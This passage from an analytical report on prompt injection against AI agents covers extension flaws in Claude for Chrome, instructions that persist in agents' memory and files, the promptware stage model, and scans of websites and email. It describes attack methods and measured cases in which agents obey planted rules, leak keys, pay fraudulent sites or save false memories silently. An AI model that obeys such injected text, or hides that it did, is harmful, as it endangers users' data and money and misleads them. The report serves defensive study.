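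The need for a click limited the attack less than it might seem. In a hypothetical case, an attacker sends the link to 1,000 employees, 5% of them click, and a fifth of those who click meet the other conditions. The attacker would then have ten agents inside the company and might need only one.

### A rogue extension and Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude act on websites where the user is already signed in. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake a user's click and start any of nine ready-made tasks in Claude for Chrome, provided it could run code on Anthropic's site claude.ai. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

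The attacker could choose only from prompts written by Anthropic. The attack falls outside the definition of prompt injection used here because the model never reads an attacker's text, though Manifold classes it as indirect prompt injection. It worked the same way with three Claude models because the fault was in the extension. The low injection rates that Anthropic reports for its newest models therefore do not measure exposure to this attack.

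In the default mode, Claude then displays a box asking for approval, which the user must click before Claude reads any mail. In a mode named "Act without asking", the task runs silently. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the extension's code and confirmed the weakness. Its account describes Claude reading the mail but no step that would send the contents to the attacker, so the demonstration does not show a completed theft.

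Manifold reported this flaw and a second one on 21 May. The second would let a particular web address open Claude's side panel with all permission checks already off. Anthropic closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the faked click under an earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the second as informative only, because only the extension can set that address, and does so only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

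Manifold replied that the code was unchanged eight releases later, and that Anthropic had marked the earlier report as resolved before 9 June. As of 14 July there was no patch. Anthropic's objection to the second report is stronger, since The Hacker News agrees that an outsider can't reach that flaw today. The flaw would become dangerous only if someone found another one that exposed it.

The earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw the firm LayerX disclosed in spring 2026. It let any extension, even one with no special permissions, send Claude any instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the researchers complained that any extension could still request those tasks.

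All of this assumes that the victim has installed a malicious extension, a large assumption but not one specific to Claude. In September 2026 researchers at Forever Security used a single extension to take over the AI features of five browser products, including Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. It could read the victim's local files on both Comet and Chrome, and on Chrome it could also access the camera and microphone. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft had fixed their products by the time of publication, and describes the findings as demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild.

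The vendors' payments to Forever Security roughly indicate how seriously each took the problem. Google and Perplexity paid $7,000 each, Microsoft $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. The amounts partly reflect the extension's access, since in Opera's and Anthropic's products it could direct the agent but not read local files.

A malicious extension can do harm without any AI, for example by reading the pages it has permission to see. An agent adds to the risk because an extension with very little access of its own can use the agent's. ClaudeBleed let an extension reach the user's inbox through Claude, even though Chrome would not have given the extension access to it.

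### What a proof of concept can and cannot show

A successful demonstration proves that every step up to the harmful action was possible at once in at least one real configuration, which laboratory tests rarely establish. That is enough to justify a fix, even if the vendor doesn't know how often the attack works.

However, a single demonstration doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, and of the four cases, only agentjacking came with a measured success rate. Researchers choose their target, refine the attack until it works and publish that version. They seldom report which products they failed to break, so the number of published attacks can't show what share of products is vulnerable.

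A demonstration also does not show how many customers were exposed. EchoLeak probably exposed a large share of Copilot's users, because the default settings were enough. For Claude for Chrome, the number depends on how many people have both a malicious extension and "Act without asking" switched on, and no one has published that figure.

Most demonstrated attacks also no longer work by the time the public hears of them. Nobody can now use EchoLeak or AgentForger as their discoverers did. How often researchers find new ways to attack the same products is more useful evidence. Before ClaudeBleed, Claude's extension had another flaw, ShadowPrompt, which let any website insert prompts as though the user had typed them, without a click. Anthropic fixed it, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that reducing what the agent can reach limits the damage more than fixing individual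 bugs does. Soon after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could influence its agent, Fortune reported. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days of July 2026.

Whether a criminal would use any of these attacks depends on what else they could do with the same effort. Someone who can persuade an employee to click a link could send an ordinary phishing page instead. AgentForger had two advantages over phishing: the link led to the real ChatGPT site, and the attacker never needed the victim's password. But it worked only on people who used one particular product. The extension attacks have a harder first step, and many thieves have simpler alternatives.

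EchoLeak and agentjacking compare better with an attacker's other options. An intelligence service that wants one official's documents would have few easier options than EchoLeak's email, which nobody has to open. Agentjacking suits a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs, because he can send the same false report to thousands of projects, and stolen cloud keys are useful whoever owned them.

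The absence of known criminal use is only moderately reassuring, and it is less reassuring where abuse is harder to detect. Microsoft and OpenAI run the services that researchers attacked and can search their own records for signs of abuse. In the agentjacking case, the evidence is split between Sentry, which holds the false report, and the developer's computer, where the command runs and looks like a repair the developer asked for.

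## Attacks that stay in an agent's memory and settings

Most prompt injections end with the session. When the user starts a new task, the harness assembles fresh input for the model that no longer includes the attacker's text. To keep control for longer, an attacker has to store an instruction where the harness will load it again. AgentForger did this by creating a new agent that ran on a schedule, but ordinary agents already have several places where an instruction can be stored and reloaded.

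### Where an instruction can stay

| Place | What writes to it | When the agent reads it again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The agent, and sometimes the user | In every session, or when a search turns up the note | The user or agent deletes or rewrites the note, or the user restores an earlier copy |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | Users, agents, and any program that can write to the folder | When a session starts in that folder | Someone edits or deletes the file |
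| Installed skills and plugins | The publisher, at installation and in updates | When a task calls for the skill | The user uninstalls it |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Whenever the agent connects to the tool | The user disconnects the tool, or the supplier changes the text |
| Outside pages on a schedule | The page's owner, or anyone who can post there | At every scheduled run | The owner edits the page, or the user cancels the schedule |

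Agents routinely write to their own memory. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the memory is a folder of text files that the agent edits as it works. Other products keep notes in a database and search it for those that seem relevant. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker's text is certain to come back if the harness loads it into every session, whereas text in a searchable store comes back only if a query matches it.

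An instruction file holds the rules for a project, such as how to format code or run tests. Codex and Cursor read AGENTS.md when they start. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it also reads AGENTS.md if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers share these files in public repositories, and *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

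A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. Uninstalling a malicious skill may not be enough, because any entries it wrote to the agent's memory files would remain. Gadgil and colleagues cite a campaign in which skills from ClawHub, an online registry, wrote such entries.

Every tool also comes with a description that tells the model what the tool does, and users seldom see it. Chu describes how a malicious tool server can look like any other to the agent while hiding instructions in these descriptions that make the agent send out data.

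If an agent rereads an outside page on a schedule, an attacker who controls the page can change it at any time and doesn't have to store anything in the user's account. AI Paper Delta's *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* reports that OpenClaw's scheduled runs share their context with the user's own conversations, so text from a social feed can also pass into long-term memory without the user seeing it. Some websites publish guidance files for AI agents, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes an attack through one of these files.

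### The promptware model

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security staff use to describe network intrusions, and apply the model to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. Their case-by-case table gives these totals:

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
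|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or standing rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for useful files, tools and permissions | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions over time | 2 |
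| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Action on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, though command and control requires some persistence. No case completed more than five stages. The table shows 22 cases that completed at least four, but the paper's abstract reports "at least twenty-one" and its introduction at least fifteen.

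In nine of the 17 cases of persistence, the text sat in an email, document or similar item that the agent might retrieve again. EchoLeak is one of these, although its email could do its damage the first time Copilot retrieved it. Six cases changed the agent's memory or settings, and one used a code repository. The last, Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, lasted only as long as the session, so it doesn't count as persistent control in the sense used here. The table lists no persistence for a malicious tool server that stole users' conversations, even though an agent reads a server's descriptions each time it connects.

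Security researchers produced all 17. The paper presents only one case, Freysa, as a real financial loss. Freysa was a public contest in November 2024 in which people tried to talk an AI agent into giving up its cryptocurrency, and the 482nd attempt won about $47,000. The winner typed directly to the agent, and the attack involved no persistence. A note in the bibliography links another case, in which hidden text manipulated ChatGPT's search answers, to a cryptocurrency theft, but the table records only manipulated output. The model is therefore weak evidence about what criminals do, though it is a good guide to what researchers can do.

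Persistence appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, five of twelve from 2024 and twelve of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This increase may partly reflect selection, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and researchers get more attention for an elaborate attack than for another simple one.

### From one demonstration to measured rates

In the best-known early case, from September 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory when ChatGPT browsed it. The instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's later conversations. A month later, he demonstrated remote control by storing an instruction that made ChatGPT keep checking an outside page for new commands.

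Researchers have since repeated the attack on other products and through other routes. In August 2025 Rehberger used a source-code file to plant a lasting instruction in the memory of Windsurf, a coding tool. In January 2026 the security firm Radware showed an attack on ChatGPT that began with an email or a shared file, stayed in memory and could copy itself to other users.

These demonstrations did not show how often such attacks work. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another. Several such benchmarks appeared in July 2026, including a set of 1,227 cases in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

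*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic of the July tests. The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback. He knows that the victim uses a personal agent, but not which model it runs on, what its memory contains or when it will read the message. The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the emails, and had it practise on their own imitation of such an agent. Each email was meant to plant one false fact or preference. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session.

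When the agent checked its mail on a schedule with no user present, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the mail check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five kinds of handwritten attack never succeeded against either model, so success depended heavily on the attacker's skill.

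Much of the success depended on the agent not revealing the attack in its reply. When the user's request also asked the agent to say what it had checked and done, success against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed the attack. Sonnet 4.6's replies revealed less, and 23.2% of attacks on it still succeeded. The researchers tested this only with a user present, and it would not help if nobody read the agent's report.

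The model MiniMax-M2.5 often exposed the attack by accident because it included its working notes in its replies. Developers treat such leaks as bugs, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned memories to become harder to notice as agents get better at working silently.

In some ways, the test is easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. It starts with the email already in the inbox, so the attacker doesn't have to get past spam filters. Each case also includes a later question to which the false memory is relevant, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for one. Even after saving false memories, the models were somewhat less likely to act on those about computer security than on other kinds.

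### Rules planted in instruction files

Gadgil and colleagues tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files, but simple attempts using outside content failed. This is consistent with the failure of the handwritten emails against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't show whether a trained attacker like MemGhost would do better.

They then planted rules directly in the files and measured what the agents did, with ten runs for each pairing of model and rule. This assumes that the attacker has already managed to get a rule into the files, which is the hardest part of the attack. One rule told the agent to add code that printed the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 80% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another rule called for an outdated software package with known security holes, which looks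 like routine project set-up. Haiku, Opus and GPT-5.5 installed it in 80% to 100% of runs. A rule to recommend a particular credit card worked every time on GPT-5.5 and never on Opus.

A model can refuse to follow a planted rule and still leave it in place. Opus never leaked the key, but the key-leaking rule was still in the file at the end of every three-session sequence. In the credit-card case, Opus warned the user and offered to delete the rule, then waited for an answer. The two GPT models usually deleted the key-leaking rule and wrote a safety rule in its place. But GPT-5.2 did not recognise the package rule as an attack and moved it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

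A leftover rule becomes dangerous again if the user switches to a weaker model, for example after reaching a usage limit. Code the agent wrote under the rule can also make it more likely to follow the rule later. In the repeated test, Haiku added the key-leaking code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code left over from the first session, which made the rule look like normal practice.

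Both July studies used models that predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so current rates may be lower. A separate test of OpenClaw shows the same general pattern, in which agents trust stored text more than incoming text. According to Failure First's *Your Agent, Their Asset*, poisoning any one part of the agent's stored state raised the attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

### The file in the downloads folder

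In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious instruction file found on a customer's computer. A coding agent had started its session in the Downloads folder, which contained an AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Following an instruction in the file, the agent tried to install function-color, a software package already known to be malicious. The company said its monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

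The firm Forever showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, with a name and contents the attacker chooses. Operating systems restrict downloaded programs but treat text files as harmless. An agent started in the Downloads folder reads the planted file as a set of rules. When Forever tested the attack, Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half, according to the blogger rulestack in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*.

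This is stronger evidence of hostile intent than any of the research demonstrations, because the file and the package were both real. But it involves only one file on one machine, and the attack failed. Forever established only that attackers could drop such files from the web, although it claims in its headline that they are doing so. The customer might have downloaded the file by hand, or another program might have put it there.

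The attack also requires the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Forever's customers do this, and that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there on their machines. These figures measure exposure to the attack, and Forever, like Tenet, has an interest in reporting large numbers because it sells monitoring for AI agents. Forever says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed. The two companies could still make their agents treat the Downloads folder differently from a project the user has set up.

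### Whether persistence pays

The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask today, because a stored instruction can stay unused until a suitable task comes up. The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that investigators will struggle to find the cause once the original message has disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security firm Forcepoint describes a case in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that the agent trusts in unrelated work weeks later.

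One success can also pay repeatedly. Suppose a stored instruction has a chance s of surviving from each session to the next. The expected number of sessions it reaches is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

With s at 0.9 the instruction reaches ten sessions on average, and with s at 0.5 only two. If planting a lasting instruction works a fifth as often as an immediate attack, it is the better choice only when it reaches more than five sessions, which means s must be above 0.8. This assumes every session is equally valuable to the attacker. A thief who has already copied a password has little use for a second session, but a spy can read new mail every day and a dishonest seller can profit from each recommendation.

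Nobody has published a good estimate of s for ordinary use. The July studies covered a few sessions at most, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test how memories fade over weeks. Agents compress long histories to save space and can lose instructions in the process, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls "instruction amnesia". This could erase a user's safety rule as easily as an attacker's rule.

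Users can open a memory file and delete what they don't recognise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume that few people do this routinely. Notes in a database are also harder to check than a text file. *Taming OpenClaw* suggests restoring the agent's state from a saved checkpoint. This works only if the checkpoint is older than the attack, so the user has to know roughly when the attack happened.

Replacing the model does not necessarily stop the attack, because the stored text remains. A newer model may refuse the instruction, or it may follow it more consistently. GPT-5.5 obeyed the credit-card rule in every run, while the older GPT-5.2 obeyed it in 40% of runs.

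Ordinary malware is the strongest alternative to planting instructions in an agent's memory or settings, because it doesn't depend on a model following them. In several cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, the injection only got code running on the computer, and the attack then continued through conventional remote-access software. Cisco demonstrated the reverse, using a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory files and settings, which affected every project even after a restart. Anthropic has since blocked that route. But an attacker whose package already runs on the victim's machine could usually steal the files directly.

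An outsider can't easily install malware on a vendor's servers, so when an assistant runs there, as ChatGPT does, its memory, connected tools and scheduled tasks may be the only places where an attack can persist. Memory also suits an attacker who wants to bias an agent's advice without stealing anything, because a false preference looks much like a real one.

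## What scans of websites and email have found

The malicious AGENTS.md file that Forever Security reported was one file on one computer. Other researchers have searched billions of web pages for injected text, to learn how common it is and what its writers want. These scans count attempts, because they cover only the first of the five steps in an attack, placing the text. They can't show whether an agent read the text, obeyed it or did any harm.

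### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Their main source was the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for known injection phrases, checked the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000.

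Most of the text came from the sites themselves. Some 78.4% of the injections were in a site's own content, 20.1% in content hosted on someone else's platform and 1.4% in user interactions. The typical case is therefore a site owner addressing the machines that visit, and not a criminal who has planted a comment on someone else's page. The aims fit this picture, although one injection can have several:

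| Aim of the text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

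Most of these texts come from site owners trying to spoil the work of crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. The table's last row comes closest to the thefts that researchers have demonstrated on real products, but nine of its 13 injections are only requests for the developer's standing instructions. Another 157 injections, which the table includes under disruption, contain commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database.

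An agent is very unlikely to come across by chance one of the ten pages that try to extract information. If it read 1,000 pages a day at random, it would take more than 300 years, on average, to find one. Real agents don't read at random, however, and attackers can push a page up the search results.

People also copy each other's injections. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of cases. About 66% of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. Fraudulent sites seldom last that long, so the age of these injections fits protests and jokes better than crime.

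About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that a browser never displays. The largest group, 7,887 injections, is in the headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. Others are in programmers' comments or in data meant for search engines. Even in the parts that browsers display, site owners usually hid the text, for example by matching its colour to the background. The researchers could confirm only 236 injections as visible to a human visitor.

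Many agents work only from a page's text or a screenshot of it, so they never receive the headers. About half of the injections in the collection were hidden in headers and could not affect these agents.

### How models responded to the text

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 distinct injections, each with a page where it had been found, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. They checked every answer by hand to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of the request.

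| Format | What the model receives | Obeyed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without any markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code, including comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injected instructions in about 1.6% of all runs. The highest rate was 8.0%, for the three smallest models on plain text. Larger models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed them in five of their 800 runs across all formats.

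The researchers give two reasons why structured formats lowered the rate. First, source code lets a model detect that a sentence was placed in a comment or made invisible. Conversion to plain text removes those clues, so the injected sentence looks like any other. Second, source code is much longer than plain text, and some models ran out of room for it and failed before they could follow any instructions, which lowered the rate without showing resistance to injection.

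The failures explain only a small part of the difference. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for the raw response, still far below 3.9%. Snapshots rarely caused failures, yet models followed injected instructions in them no more often than in HTML. Some uncertainty remains because the small models, which followed the instructions most often, also failed most often.

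The 3.9% may be too low. Converting a page to plain text usually removes comments and headers along with the markup, so some of the plain-text runs may not have contained an injection.

The benefit of structure is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that role tags do little to stop a model from following injected text, because the two kinds of markup carry different information. A role tag identifies a passage only as coming from a tool, which is true of everything on the page. The markup in these tests can show that someone hid a particular sentence from human readers, which is a good reason to distrust that sentence.

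The closed models flagged the injected text in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model flagged the text but still followed its instructions.

These trials measured changes to a summary and gave the models no tools, so a successful injection could only spoil an answer. Agents with tools might behave differently, and the researchers make no claim about them.

### Google's scan and the 32% rise

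In April 2026 Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, which saves two to three billion pages a month. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

The later stages matter because most pages with these phrases are articles that explain prompt injection. Real injections are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber them. If one page in 100,000 contains a real injection and a filter wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000, the filter will raise about 100 false alarms for every real injection.

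Google sorted most of what remained into six groups:

- pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone
- guidance from site owners who want AI summaries to include useful context
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy files on the user's machine

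Google classed only the attempts at theft and the destructive commands as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and they were less sophisticated than the promotional texts. It thought the destructive commands were unlikely to work and that most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working methods for stealing data in 2025.

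Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or from 25 to 33, which a single prankster with a few websites could cause. The figure is weak evidence of a trend, though Google expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow as agents become more capable and attacks get cheaper.

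Some press coverage went well beyond these findings. TechForge (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had found text intended to manipulate agents but did not report that any agent had obeyed it.

### Single cases from security companies

Security companies have mostly published individual examples. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 22 techniques it had seen on live websites. Some hide the injected text from human visitors, and others disguise its wording so that filters don't recognise it.

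Unit 42's most important example is a page that advertised military-style glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it, and the page contained 24 separate attempts to deliver this instruction. The attacker clearly wanted money and chose a sensible target, because an ad checker has to read every page that advertisers submit. But Unit 42 was "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

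Unit 42 listed 12 other cases, including a page that told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, a site that asked for favourable reviews of a spa, and a personal page that told hiring software to rate its owner highly. It graded each case by the writer's intent rather than the outcome, so a page that tells agents to delete their database counts as "critical", however unlikely an agent is to do so.

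Unit 42 also published percentages without totals. Demands for irrelevant output made up 28.6% of its detections, and attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. Its report gives the share aimed at content moderation as 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the placements Unit 42 recorded, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm fewer than 2% of their injections as visible. The two teams used different data and classified placements differently, so neither figure describes the web as a whole. A filter that checks only for hidden text could still miss many injections.

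Forcepoint followed in April with ten cases. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani documents the text on each page but no agent that acted on it, although he concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". Some of the cases also look less threatening than their labels. One page tells the model to write a poem about corn. Another asks for a secret key, which Sewani classes as attempted theft, but it also tells assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so the page may well be a training exercise.

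Sewani takes repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but no evidence of coordination. People copying a joke or a protest from one another would also produce repeated wording.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July, provides the strongest evidence of criminal intent. It describes two campaigns. In the first, attackers disguised a website as the documentation for a piece of Python software and used search-engine tricks to make it appear when developers looked for help. In hidden text, they told coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence, and directed them to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a service for sharing code, with ten repositories that linked to similar websites.

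A Zscaler research director told SC Media that he suspected the attackers had chosen amounts low enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. The attackers also used the page to request the same payment from human visitors, so they could profit even if no agent paid.

In the second campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed AI systems to treat it as DeBank's official site and rank it first. An agent that followed these instructions could send its user to a fraudulent page without taking any unusual action.

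Zscaler then tested both sites on its own agent with each of 26 models. The agent had a payment tool with no spending limit, but no real money. Four models made the payment, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition. Two models accepted the false DeBank site as genuine under some conditions, but no model did when it could compare the site with the real one. These are laboratory results, though Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

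The companies' lists also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some attackers twice. The page with the $5,000 demand is in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists. A page designed to make agents buy running shoes is one of Unit 42's 12 cases, and Zscaler linked it to the same GitHub account as the Python site.

### Injected text in email

Outsiders can't search private mailboxes, so the evidence on email comes from companies that filter it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. It contained a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for an AI assistant. Even if the recipient ignored the message, the assistant's summary might still present it as legitimate or urgent.

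Adding hidden text to phishing emails is a realistic way to use prompt injection. A criminal already sending these emails can add it with almost no extra effort, and loses little if assistants ignore it. The attack doesn't need an agent with special permissions, because the human still opens the attachment. But Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the account describes what the text could make an assistant do without reporting a case in which one did it.

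Scans for prompt injection can greatly overstate it by counting other attacks. Microsoft's security team searched for emails that hid instructions to AI systems in invisible characters. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages turned out to be ordinary phishing. The senders were using the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them.

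Forcepoint's PromptSpy was a demonstration, not an attack seen in use. Kumar's *PromptSpy* describes a simulation in which a made-up sender emails a made-up employee about a conference. Forcepoint built it to show how an AI assistant and a human might read the same message differently. Kumar calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", but Forcepoint's marketing lists it under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". A later Forcepoint test, described in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, did hijack an email summariser, but it was also a laboratory experiment, run on an unguarded system.

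Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives most prominence to attackers who use AI to carry out intrusions, rather than to attacks on agents. It also covers indirect prompt injection, and SecurityBrief US mentions detections of longer malicious payloads among its findings. Those detections count text that looked malicious and don't measure how many agents obeyed it. In November, Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) warned that hidden instructions could steer companies' agents and expose sensitive data.

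### Attempts and successes

An agent is compromised only if it reads the attacker's text and acts on it. To show that this happened, an investigator needs evidence from the agent's side, such as a log of its actions, or from the attacker's side, such as a payment. None of these studies has such evidence from outside a laboratory.

| Source | Kind of evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Count of 15,387 injections, and a laboratory test | Text on public websites |
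| Google | Percentage rise, without totals | More malicious text in the archive |
| Unit 42 | 13 single cases, and percentages without totals | Text on live websites, some with criminal intent |
| Sewani | Ten single cases | Text on live websites |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, and a laboratory test | Criminal attempts to get payments and visitors |
| Barracuda, in Mascellino | One email from a campaign of unknown size | A criminal attempt to influence assistants |
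| Microsoft, in The News International | Count of more than 1.3 million messages in a day | Mostly ordinary phishing |
| Check Point Research | Count of detections | Text that looked malicious |
| Kumar | Simulation | No use by attackers |

Zscaler came closest to checking whether the attack had worked, because payments to a cryptocurrency wallet are public. The wallet on the false Python site had received money, but every payment was larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the payments came from earlier schemes. This is good evidence that few or no agents had paid in cryptocurrency, but it doesn't cover card payments, which leave no public record.

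Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's public database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler had reported no losses, and the only agent payments in its account were made by its own test agent, with no real money. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases will count some attempts as thefts.

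### What the scans miss

All the large scans start by searching for known phrases, so they find familiar attacks much more easily than new ones. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tell the model to drop its current task, but their search terms were largely designed to catch such instructions. A false statement that contains no instruction would not match those terms. In the Amazon benchmark, false rules influenced agents more often than direct orders did, so the scans may be missing some of the most effective text. They also tend to miss injections in other languages and in images.

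Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for two reasons. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and other sites that require a login, where an outsider's comment would reach an agent working for its user. A malicious site can also show its injected text only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

The low compliance rates similarly reflect only the text people have published so far, most of it crude and much of it not meant to harm a user. In the MemGhost test, handwritten emails never succeeded against agents that a trained attacker could often fool. A skilled criminal's success rate could therefore be far higher than 1.6%.

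Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler, Barracuda and Check Point sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler end their accounts by recommending their own products. Google sells AI agents and has some reason to reassure customers, though it also predicts that attacks will increase. These companies' reports of what they found on a page are more reliable than their judgments of how dangerous it is.

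The biggest gap in this evidence is targeted attacks. A criminal who wants to reach thousands of agents has to leave text in many places, where a scan can find it, but a spy may need only one email, and the only copies may be in the victim's mailbox and on the mail provider's servers. The scans support the conclusion that criminals had not filled the public web with effective injections by early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about whether states use prompt injection against chosen victims.

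## What criminals and state actors have done

A scan can find malicious text on a website but seldom shows who wrote it. Investigators who follow particular groups can often say more, but their reports, and the press coverage of them, tend to mix prompt injection, in which an attacker injects instructions into an AI system that the victim runs, with two other activities. In one, the attacker uses AI as a tool, for example to write phishing emails. In the other, the attacker steals the passwords and keys that an agent uses, by the same methods thieves use on any other account.

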